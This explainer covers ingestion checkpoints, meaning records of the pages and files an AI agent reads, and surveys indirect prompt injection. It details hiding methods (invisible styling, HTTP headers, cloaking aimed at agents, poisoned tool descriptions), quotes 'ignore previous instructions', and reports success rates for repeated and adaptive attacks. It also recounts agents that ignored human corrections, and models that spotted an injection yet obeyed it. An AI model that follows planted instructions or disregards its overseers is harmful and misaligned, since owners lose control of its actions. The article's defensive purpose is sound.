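# Ingestion checkpoints for AI agents: recording the documents and web content an agent reads

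## What an ingestion checkpoint is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system that produces text in response to text) works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an order form. Along the way it reads a lot of material that its owner did not write, such as web pages, emails, PDFs and database records. This reading changes what the agent does next, which is usually the purpose but sometimes causes problems.

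An ingestion checkpoint is a point in an agent's software where the software inspects a document or piece of web content and makes a record of it, before or as it enters the model's input. This entry is called ingestion. If someone later finds a strange purchase or a deleted file, they can use the record to establish what the agent had read by the time it acted.

Suppose a company asks a purchasing agent to compare laptop suppliers and order from the best one. The agent reads supplier page A, review page B, price list C (a PDF) and company policy D, then places an order with supplier B. Review page B contains text, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI agents to order from supplier B. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. The agent may have chosen supplier B because of that text or because the price list showed it was cheapest, and the order alone doesn't show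 which.

### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model running in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome, and starts again. The software that runs this loop, which the report calls the harness, handles more of an agent's operation than the word "agent" suggests.

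At each step the model receives a context, which is all the text and images in its input. For the purchasing agent, the first context holds the company's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with text that names an action, such as fetching supplier page A. The model cannot carry out actions itself, so the harness fetches the page and adds the result to the context. The model then receives this longer context and names the next action, and so on until the order goes out.

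In symbols, let cₜ be the context at step t, aₜ the action, and oₜ the result of the action. The model assigns a probability to each possible action given cₜ, and one of them comes out as aₜ. The harness performs it, obtains oₜ, and builds the next context:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

where the plus sign means adding text to the end. So a page that the agent read at step 2 is still part of the input at step 5, unless the software has since cut or summarised it, and it can bear on every action in between. To say that the agent "reads" a page is shorthand for this copying of text into the context. It implies nothing about understanding.

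The natural place for an ingestion checkpoint is where oₜ joins the context, because almost everything from outside enters there. A working agent has several such places, though. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes logging software that separately monitors an agent's connections to tool servers, its shell commands and its file system, because activity can run through any of them. A checkpoint on the browser tool alone would miss review page B if the agent downloaded it with a shell command.

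### Passive resources

A passive resource is material that an agent reads and that does not itself act, such as a web page, a file, an email or a database record. It can still affect what the agent does. Review page B, for example, may be the reason the order went to supplier B.

The order form, by contrast, is a tool that acts. Submitting it changes something outside the context, because supplier B then has a sale and the company owes money. An AI sales agent at supplier B would be a third case. Unlike page B, it would write its replies in response to whatever the purchasing agent had just sent, and could try another approach if the first one failed.

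Whether something is a tool or a passive resource depends more on how the agent uses it than on what it is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines a tool or service as an external system with which an agent interacts to perform its tasks, and gives the example of a flight-booking website where the agent buys tickets. The same website is a passive resource while the agent only looks up fares. A single step can also involve both. When a browser tool fetches a page, the fetch is a tool call and the returned page is a resource, so there are two things to log.

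*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, makes a similar distinction. It classes retrieval calls and tool invocations as "execution units", and retrieved documents and tool outputs as "evidence units". Evidence units also include the user's request, the agent's own intermediate claims and messages from other agents. The survey notes that the same retrieved passage is called evidence in research on citation, context in research on retrieval, and a taint source (a place where untrusted data enters) in security.

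As a rough test, material is passive if reading it does nothing except add to the context and if nobody wrote it as a reply to this particular agent. Each condition has difficult cases.

A search result page fails the second half, taken literally, because the search engine assembles the page in response to the agent's query. It still seems right to count the page as passive, since the engine takes no further part in the task after answering. The page is awkward to record because it consists largely of extracts from other people's pages. Suppose the extract from review page B includes the hidden line. The instruction has then entered the context although the agent never opened page B, and a list of opened pages would not show this. A useful record would treat the result page as a separate resource and keep the addresses the extracts came from.

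A checkpoint that inspects only the results of tool calls (the oₜ above) misses tool descriptions, which usually enter the first context, before the agent has done anything. A description is a short text that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it, so it is a passive resource even though the tool itself can act. Many agents get these descriptions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents. They also cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, so another agent may well have written the description.

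Files that the agent itself wrote earlier also need inspection, even though nothing about them looks foreign. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file under the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. Reid and colleagues argue that an origin tag would have distinguished Claude Sonnet's own empty file from a real one that it had found.

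A file counts as a passive resource whenever an agent reads it, no matter who wrote it, and the record has to include the author's identity. This also applies to files written by other agents. Reid and colleagues count a shared file as a link between two agents, just like a message, which is right for their purpose of tracing how one agent affects another. A checkpoint still treats the file as material with an author, because a file can't reply to the agent reading it.

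The hardest case is a page that a server generates on request. The server may fill in a template, or a language model may write new text for each visitor, with different text for visitors that look like AI agents. Treating the page as a passive resource works well enough if the purchasing agent sends one request and gets one page. But if the agent sends a follow-up and the next page responds to what it said, the agent and the server are in something like a conversation, and "another agent" is the better description of the server. There is no sharp line between these cases. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation whose agents work on the open internet cannot assume it knows whether a counterparty is an AI.

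An ingestion checkpoint has to keep the text that came in, together with the request that produced it, because a second request may produce something else. Ordinary pages have the same problem to a lesser degree. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers found that anyone could edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could change after someone had read and vetted it. A post's address is therefore poor evidence of what an agent read there last week.

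### Recording and blocking

A checkpoint can simply record the content an agent reads, or it can also block some of it. If the purchasing company's checkpoint only records, review page B enters the context with its hidden line, and an investigator can find the line afterwards. If the checkpoint also blocks, the software withholds the page or strips out the hidden text, so the model never receives the instruction.

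Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat the output of remote tools as untrusted, strip or quarantine anything that looks like an instruction, and log the responses so that people can oversee them and react. This is effectively an ingestion checkpoint, though they don't call it that and it covers only what tools return. In their Moltbook example, a quarantined agent with no permission to act also paraphrases the untrusted text, and the main agent works from the paraphrase. The text in the main agent's context then differs from the text on the web. A checkpoint needs to store both, because the original alone would misstate what the main agent read and the paraphrase alone would omit the line hidden in the original.

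A system can also perform one function without the other. Chan and colleagues stress that real-time monitoring does not require stored logs, and they compare a messaging service whose filter immediately deletes harmful messages with one that keeps everyone's chats. Businesses had a reason to prefer the filter because their inputs contained confidential material, and by 2024 some cloud providers offered certain customers language models without logging, though in one case an exception allowed logs to be kept for 72 hours. A filter that stores no logs may protect the purchasing agent well, but it is not an ingestion checkpoint in the sense used here because it leaves no record for an investigator to examine.

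A filter that blocks pages must judge each one as the agent reads it, so it can stop only what it already recognises. Chan and colleagues therefore think real-time monitoring is best suited to violations of clear rules, such as limits on the tools an agent may use. If the hidden line on page B is of a type that nobody has yet learned to detect, the filter lets it through. A stored copy of the page can be checked again later with better detectors, but recording the page doesn't stop the laptops from being shipped.

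### Other meanings of "checkpoint"

Engineers who build agents more often use "checkpoint" for a saved state from which a run can resume. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, works this way. As Vispute and Kadam describe it, LangGraph saves a snapshot at every step to a database, so that a developer can restart a run after a crash, go back to an earlier point, or let a human step in. They write the state at step k as

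Sₖ = (Mₖ, Cₖ, Tₖ)

where Mₖ is the message history so far, Cₖ is a set of values specific to the framework, and Tₖ is the record of tool calls with their arguments and return values.

Such a snapshot overlaps with an ingestion record. If the purchasing agent fetched review page B with a tool, Tₖ contains the text the tool returned, and probably the address. The snapshots are cumulative, so page B appears again in every later one. But a snapshot stores whatever the tool returned, without inspecting it. If the tool first converted the page to plain text, the snapshot holds only that text and doesn't show that one line was invisible on the original page. That is enough for an engineer to resume a run, but not to find out why a line looked harmless to a human reviewer.

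Reid and colleagues also use "checkpoint" for saved states, used to roll agents back after an error, and for approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a human agrees to the next action. An approval checkpoint examines the outgoing action aₜ, while an ingestion checkpoint examines the incoming observation oₜ. A manager who approves the order to supplier B may therefore know nothing about page B.

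In tamper-evident logs, a checkpoint is a signed commitment to everything in the log up to a given entry. It protects a record after someone has made it, so an ingestion record might well use such checkpoints.

### Origins

The idea of keeping such records comes from a wider proposal to log what agents do. In 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, Chan and colleagues expected that people would one day hand over commercial and administrative work to agents. They argued that governing this work would require visibility, which they defined as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They proposed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They defined an activity log as a record of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, where inputs include data from users, tools, other agents or any other party. Investigators would mainly use the log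 after an incident to try to trace the source of a harm.

They left the level of detail open. A log might contain only summaries or everything, and they thought this should depend on how risky the agent's work is, since fuller logs cost more and expose more private information, including the data of anyone whose files the agent can access. They also distinguished the logs of whoever runs the agent from those of whoever provides the tool. In the purchasing case, the review site's log might show that a visitor had fetched page B, but only the company's log could show that the visitor then ordered laptops.

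Agent frameworks already logged some actions at that time, and research has grown since. Wang and colleagues gathered 71 works on tracing agent runs, including 16 from 2024 and 24 from 2026. They found them by following citations from a chosen starting set, so the counts show the trend only roughly.

Standards have followed, including the Agent Control Standard of 2026. Reid and colleagues report that AIUC-1, a standard against which companies can have their agents assessed, requires logging the full chain of execution. They say such logs should capture actions, messages between agents, state changes, intermediate outputs and "relevant context". Their list has no separate entry for a web page that the agent only read. Such a page could be covered only by "relevant context", and whoever builds the log has to decide whether that means recording the page's text, its address, or nothing.

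## How content an agent reads changes what it does

Reading a page can change an agent's next action as much as a request from its owner can, because the model receives both as text in the same context. The purchasing agent's context includes the company's request and policy D, along with whatever supplier A and the writer of review page B chose to publish.

### Instructions and data in one context

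Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. For example, when a website looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately. The database then treats the name as data, without interpreting what it means, even if someone typed a command into the form.

Language models have no separation between instructions and the other content they read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to how developers build applications. Developers combine their own instructions with other people's material in one natural-language context, and nothing reliably preserves the boundary between the two.

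Agent software usually puts markers around the parts of a context so that the model can distinguish the developer's text, the user's text and tool output. Developers also train models to give tool output less authority. This helps a good deal, but the model has only learned a tendency, and the harness cannot guarantee that it will hold on the next page. Attackers can also imitate the markers. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026), a report for the security company Forcepoint, describes a web page with a hidden comment that opened and closed with a fake "system override" label. Another page contained a string made to look like one of Anthropic's internal control codes.

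Telling the model to ignore every instruction it reads wouldn't work either. A company policy may require a manager's approval for large orders, and an agent that installs software has to follow the installation guide. The agent needs to judge whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, and it often can't tell from the text.

### Four routes from reading to action

Content can change what an agent does through a planted instruction, a false fact, framing or selection, or ordinary use. Security research focuses on planted instructions, such as the hidden line on review page B. If the model follows that line, the author of page B has in effect given the company's agent an order.

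False information can change what an agent does even if it contains no instructions. Suppose someone alters price list C so that supplier B's laptops appear to be the cheapest. The agent would compare the prices correctly but order from the wrong supplier, and a reviewer would see nothing odd in its reasoning. *AI Agent Traps* (March 2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites research in which adding a handful of carefully written documents to a large knowledge base reliably changed a model's answers to chosen questions. A false statement can also enter an agent's memory and affect later sessions.

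Framing and selection can influence an agent even when every statement in its context is true. A supplier can describe its laptops in authoritative language, or a search engine can put one supplier's pages first. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, shopping agents read anxiety-inducing stories and then chose groceries on a budget, and the nutritional quality of their baskets fell. In others, models judged the same text differently when the researchers changed the name of its supposed author, and used information from the middle of a long input less than information from its beginning or end. This effect of position can occur without an attacker, so the order in which the purchasing agent happened to open its pages may have affected its choice of supplier.

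In ordinary use, the agent does its intended job, such as reading a genuine price list, finding the lowest price and ordering accordingly. Influence here means the difference a resource made to the probability of an action, so price list C should have a lot of influence on the order. If the agent would have placed the same order without the list, something is wrong with the agent. The list may well have had more influence than the hidden line on page B, which a well-trained model would probably ignore.

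Evidence that a page strongly influenced an order is not a sign of an attack. An investigator also has to ask whether the page's content was true, whether its author was entitled to direct the agent, and whether the content gave a good reason for the order.

### Pages that people and agents see differently

A web page's source code contains much more than a person sees in the browser. An agent may receive that source code, only the text extracted from it, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree (an outline of the page intended for screen readers). *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that converting a page between these forms can remove or alter an injection. Two agents that visit the same address may therefore read different content, and a human reviewer may see something different from both.

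Khodayari and colleagues searched web archives and internet scans for known injection phrases, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Human visitors could not see about 87% of them. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, which browsers don't display. Site operators had mostly put these in a non-standard header called X-AI, evidently meant for machines. Others were in source code comments or in metadata, which describes a page to search engines and other software.

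People who put injections in the body of the page, where a visitor might have noticed them, mostly used styling to hide them. They matched the text colour to the background, covered the text with another element, or shrank it to a pixel. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded these pages in a browser in January 2026, only about 5% of the injections in the page body were visible. About a third had disappeared since the original crawl.

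Text can also be hidden in documents. Franklin and colleagues cite a study of scientific manuscripts whose authors had added instructions in white or tiny type. The instructions remained after the PDFs were converted to plain formatted text, and language models that reviewed the papers became significantly more likely to recommend acceptance. Price list C is a PDF, so the purchasing agent could encounter the same trick. An attacker can also supply a font file that displays different letters from those stored in the document.

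The effect of hidden text depends partly on how the harness prepares the page. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of their injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on source code, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the raw server response. The researchers attribute the higher rate on plain text to text extraction, which removes signs in the source code that a line was hidden, such as a comment marker or a zero font size.

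This is plausible, but the comparison makes the longer forms look safer than they are. About 20% of the runs on source code and 26% of those on raw responses ended in errors, largely because the input was too long for the model, and a model that produces no usable summary can't follow an injection either. Even so, the finding is another reason for a checkpoint to keep the original page alongside the converted text.

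A server can also send agents a different page from the one people see, a practice known as cloaking. Franklin and colleagues describe a server script that checks a visitor's browser attributes, network address and behaviour for signs of automation. If the visitor appears to be an AI agent, the server returns a page that looks identical but contains an injection. An investigator who later opens the address in an ordinary browser gets the harmless version. Researchers who study web archives have the same problem, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their count misses any page that shows its injection only to particular agents.

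### The six types in *AI Agent Traps*

Franklin and colleagues define an agent trap as content engineered to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. They sort these traps into six types by what each one attacks.

| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | A command in a source-code comment |
| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | Loaded language, or a harmful request dressed up as a security exercise |
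| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | A false statement planted in a knowledge base |
| Behavioural control | Its actions | An email that induces the agent to send out private files |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A fabricated headline that makes trading agents all sell together |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | Output that wears reviewers down until they approve anything |

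The researchers acknowledge that these types overlap. The hidden line on review page B counts as content injection because of where its author put it, and as behavioural control because of what it is meant to achieve. The definition also leaves out honest mistakes. An out-of-date price list could cause the same bad order as a forged one, and an investigator would want a record of it just as much.

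The evidence is much better for some types than for others. The paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop types as a more theoretical threat. It calls one systemic attack, in which an attacker splits a command into harmless-looking fragments across several sources, "currently more hypothetical", and the evidence it cites for that attack comes from related experiments on single models. Franklin went further on X, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

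There is plenty of direct evidence for content injection. Franklin and colleagues cite a study of 280 web pages in which hidden instructions altered 15–29% of the summaries, depending on the model. They also cite the WASP benchmark, in which simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's whole goal far less often. An agent may start to follow an injection, then either fail to finish or return to its original task. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these outcomes the researchers counted.

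### Injections found on the web

Laboratory tests show what injections can do, but not how many people are planting them. Google, in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), looked for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most initial matches were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use.

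The remaining injections included pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. Some were benign, such as a request that AI summarisers add useful context for the site's readers. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It judged the attacks unsophisticated and noted that the archive leaves out most social media.

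Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in a million. Site operators had placed about 80% of these injections on their own sites. Across all the researchers' data, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect content from reuse, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. These figures suggest that the typical author is a site owner annoyed with scrapers and that thieves are a minority.

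The count is a lower bound, because the researchers searched for known phrases and would have missed subtle wording and most injections in languages other than English. It also covers crawled pages, which may differ from the pages that agents read. Chen and colleagues, from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, started with pages that a deployed browser agent had opened between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and keyword patterns had flagged about 1.1 million distinct pages as suspicious. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent, and 58,036 pages received at least four yes votes out of six. Agents in everyday use therefore do encounter injections. But these pages were only 5.3% of those flagged, so by this test about 19 in 20 of the initial alarms were false.

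Two security companies have described individual cases in more detail. Both sell products that block such pages, so they have a reason to present the threat as large.

Sewani lists ten injections that Forcepoint found by searching live websites for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". One, in a source-code comment, gave step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another was a request for the agent's secret API key, and a third, visible on the page, contained a command to delete files. Others look more like jokes or protests, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to insert the word "cows" in summaries. Sewani treats them all as attacks but gives no example of an agent following any of them.

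He also sees the shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases, but saw no evidence of coordination. Site owners copying a well-known line from one another would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

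Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) adds tests of how agents respond. The researchers had found a site with documentation for a fake Python library. The site's author claimed that developers had to buy a $3 licence key to get rid of an error message, and repeated the claim in metadata and in text placed far off-screen. The researchers gave an agent browsing and payment tools, with no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

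The trick combines a false fact with an instruction. It works because following documentation is a coding agent's job, and some genuine services do require a paid key. A spending limit might not have prevented the payments. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen amounts of $1–5 to stay within the limits companies typically set for agents. The results for the 22 models that didn't pay are harder to interpret because Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each one, and a model that declined once might pay on another run.

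Zscaler's second test used a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The agent had to decide which sites to trust. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers included the genuine DeBank site in the context. GPT-5.4 accepted it when they supplied other web sources but left out the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when they supplied the fake site alone. The fake page's effect depended on what else the agent had read, so an investigator can't work out a page's influence from that page alone.

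Neither test shows that anyone lost money. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, mentions financial losses, but in an AI-generated summary. The only agent payments Zscaler reports took place in the sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks.

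### How often injections succeed against current models

The success rate of injections depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines a model's score as the share of test scenarios in which none of the attacker's first k attempts succeeds. Developers more often publish the share in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

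Many of the available figures come from tests by the security company Gray Swan. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built its current arena for indirect injections with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with large AI developers, and participants try to make an agent leak or destroy data or spend money without permission. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition of this kind, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

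Those rates are per attempt, and an attacker who keeps trying is much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did far worse when it operated a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers newer models, using results Anthropic published in July.

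In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test in which the attacker could learn from each failure. They exposed agents to real injections from their collection on 1,024 tasks. If an injection failed, one language model reviewed what the agent had done and a second rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The second model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

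| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | not given | 2.0% after 15 | Schneier on Security |
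| Claude Sonnet 5, rewritten web injections | 2.05% | 30.66% after up to 64 | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, rewritten web injections | 0.49% | 65.23% after up to 64 | Chen and colleagues |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean nothing. The effect of repetition is clear, though, and it varies in an interesting way. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

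1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, with p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in others.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, is more vulnerable than the formula predicts. Its attack success rate of 0.49% on a single attempt would imply about 27% after 64 attempts, but Chen and colleagues measured 65%, presumably because their attacker learned from its failures. GPT-5.5 looks safer than Sonnet 5 against unaltered injections but is about twice as vulnerable once the injections are rewritten. A test that tries each injection once can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

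The test by Chen and colleagues is severe because the attacker sees how the target agent responded to each attempt. Someone who plants text on a public page can't normally watch other people's agents, but they can often pay for access to the same model and practise on their own copy before publishing the page.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

The results for Claude Opus 5 are the best argument that better models might make ingestion checkpoints obsolete. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. These are Anthropic's results for its own model, but a drop this large is hard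 to dismiss.

Fifteen attempts is not many, though. Two of the models in Anthropic's comparison were also tested by Chen and colleagues, who allowed up to 64 attempts with rewriting. The attack success rate against Sonnet 5 was 5.9% after 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison and 30.66% in the test by Chen and colleagues. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 20.8% and 65.23%. The tests differ in other ways too, so the number of attempts can't account for the whole gap, but 2.0% is still not a safe upper limit on what an attacker could achieve against Opus 5.

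Not everyone uses the most resistant model. GPT-5.6 also comes in two other variants, Terra and Luna, and attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 30.4% of cases against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found low failure rates when attackers typed injections into the chat and higher rates when the injections arrived through tools and external content, which is how an agent gets most of what it reads.

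A company could instead screen pages with a separate detector before the agent reads them. GPT-6 Astra had the best detection scores among the general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested, but it wrongly flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.4%, depending on the form of the page. Even the lowest rate would produce 13,500 false alarms per million harmless pages, while Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 crawled pages per million. The true number is surely higher, and agents probably encounter more injections than a crawler does, but false alarms would still far outnumber real injections in ordinary browsing.

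A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues found that some models could identify an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. Khodayari and colleagues saw six runs in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

Schneier on Security argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much easier. The measurements fit that description. Even if a future model never followed instructions from anyone but its owner, a forged price in price list C could still mislead it. The purchasing agent would read the false price, compare it correctly with the others, and send the order to the wrong supplier. A perfect score on Gray Swan's and Anthropic's tests wouldn't rule this out, because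 they measure resistance to planted instructions that lead to harmful actions.

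## How a checkpoint records an ingested resource

One software component fetches review page B, another converts it to text, a filter may remove part of it, and the harness adds what remains to the model's context. Any of them can change the page, so an investigator needs to know what each one received and what it passed on.

### From request to context

The process starts when the model outputs an action, in this case a request to fetch page B. The checkpoint should record whether the address came from the user, a search result or a link on another supplier's page. Without this record, an investigator can't tell whether the agent found page B in a search or followed a link that somebody had placed for it.

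Some logs also include the agent's own explanation. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)*, the documentation of a product for controlling agents, describes messages with a field for the agent's stated reason for a step. The reason is worth keeping, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

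When an agent runs a search, the checkpoint has to record the results as well as the query, because repeating the query months later is a poor way to find out what the agent read. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 queries on an artificial collection of 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but vector search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, returned varying documents for 80% of the queries. The average overlap between repeated results (the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.611. Two lists of ten with that overlap would share seven or eight documents.

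The harness then sends the request, and the server returns headers and a body, sometimes after redirecting the request to another address. *Verifiable Compliance Records for AI Usage Preferences* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a record that operators of crawlers and agents could use to show that they respected a site owner's wishes about AI use. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no formal standing there. It uses the address only to find a record, because one address can return many versions of a page, and identifies the content by a hash of the response body as received, after any decompression. Without a record of the fetch, the only evidence is whatever the address returns on the day somebody investigates.

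A hash of the body doesn't cover the headers, where Khodayari and colleagues found many injections. A checkpoint should therefore record the headers separately if the harness passes them to the model.

Next, software converts the page to text, which removes the styling that hid the line on page B. If the checkpoint keeps only the raw page, an investigator has to guess what text the software produced. Another converter, or a different version of the same one, might have dropped the line.

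The checkpoint can then inspect the text, for example with an injection detector, and assign a trust label based on where the page came from. It should record the result even when the detector finds nothing. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the detector missed the hidden line or never ran, and those failures need different fixes.

After inspection, the software decides whether to let the page in, change it, block it or ask a person. The record should also include blocked pages, because an agent that couldn't read a page may have relied on a worse source instead. The harness also usually adds a notice to the model's context that the page is unavailable.

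The harness often inserts only part of a page to save space. Suppose page B has 11,400 characters of text and the harness cuts it off after 8,000. The model receives the hidden line if it starts at character 7,200, but not if it starts at 9,000, in which case the line can't have affected the order directly. A record that lists "page B" without the exact portion inserted doesn't show whether the model received the line.

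The checkpoint should finish writing the record before the harness calls the model again. If it writes later and the software crashes first, the missing record will be for the page ingested just before the last action, which is often the one an investigator most wants.

### Requested, fetched, inserted or present

A log entry for a page can mean several things. The agent may have requested the page without receiving it, or the harness may have fetched the page and inserted only part of it. Even inserted text may no longer have been in the context when the agent acted. The following table shows how these cases could look for the purchasing agent, which places its order at step 5.

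| Resource | Requested | Fetched | Inserted | In the context at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier page A | Step 1 | Yes | All of it | No, the harness had removed it to save space |
| Review page B | Step 2 | Yes | First 8,000 of 11,400 characters | Yes, the same portion |
| Price list C | Step 3 | Yes | Pages 1–3 of 5 | Yes, the same pages |
| Company policy D | Step 4 | No, the file server failed | An error message | Yes, the error message |

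The agent placed the order without having read the company policy or the last two pages of prices, though a simple list of requests would suggest that it had read all four documents. Either gap could explain a bad order just as well as the hidden line could.

Exposure means that a resource was in the context when the agent chose an action. If p is the inserted portion of page B, the agent was exposed to the page at step t only if at least part of p was in cₜ. Step 2 returned page B, so the page can appear in c₃ and later contexts but not in c₂.

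A record made at ingestion shows when text entered the context, but not how long it stayed. To show what the context contained at step 5, the harness also has to log when it removes text, or store a list of the portions in the context each time it calls the model. The second method is simpler to check because an investigator can look up step 5 directly. Page A wasn't in the context at that step, though it may still have affected the order through an earlier action.

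### The record for page B

The full record for page B could look like this. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Value for page B | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 4127, requested at step 2, first in context at step 3 | Connecting the page to later actions |
| Time received | 6 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Matching the entry to the site's logs or an archived copy |
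| Address | Address in the search result, and final address after one redirect | Finding the page and its owner |
| Version | None stated; header gives 2 October as the last change | Telling editions of a document apart |
| Requested by | The agent, from a search result; a purchasing officer started the run | Establishing who led the agent there and on whose behalf |
| Raw bytes | 212,480 bytes, hash 9c41…e07b, copy kept | Identifying what the server sent |
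| Conversion software | Text extractor, version 3.2, with its settings | Repeating the conversion |
| Text the model received | Hash 51fa…c2d8, copy kept | Identifying what entered the context |
| Portion inserted | Characters 1–8,000 of 11,400 | Checking whether a given line was included |
| Page as people saw it | Screenshot and visible text, copies kept | Finding text hidden from people |
| Trust label | Public web, unknown author | Limiting what the page may lead the agent to do |
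| Inspection | Injection detector, version 1.4, no alarm | Separating a missed injection from a missing check |
| Decision | Let in unchanged, under policy version 7 | Explaining why the page reached the model |

The time needn't be very precise. Reilly recommends a precision no finer than one second, for privacy, and the step number already shows the order of events within a run.

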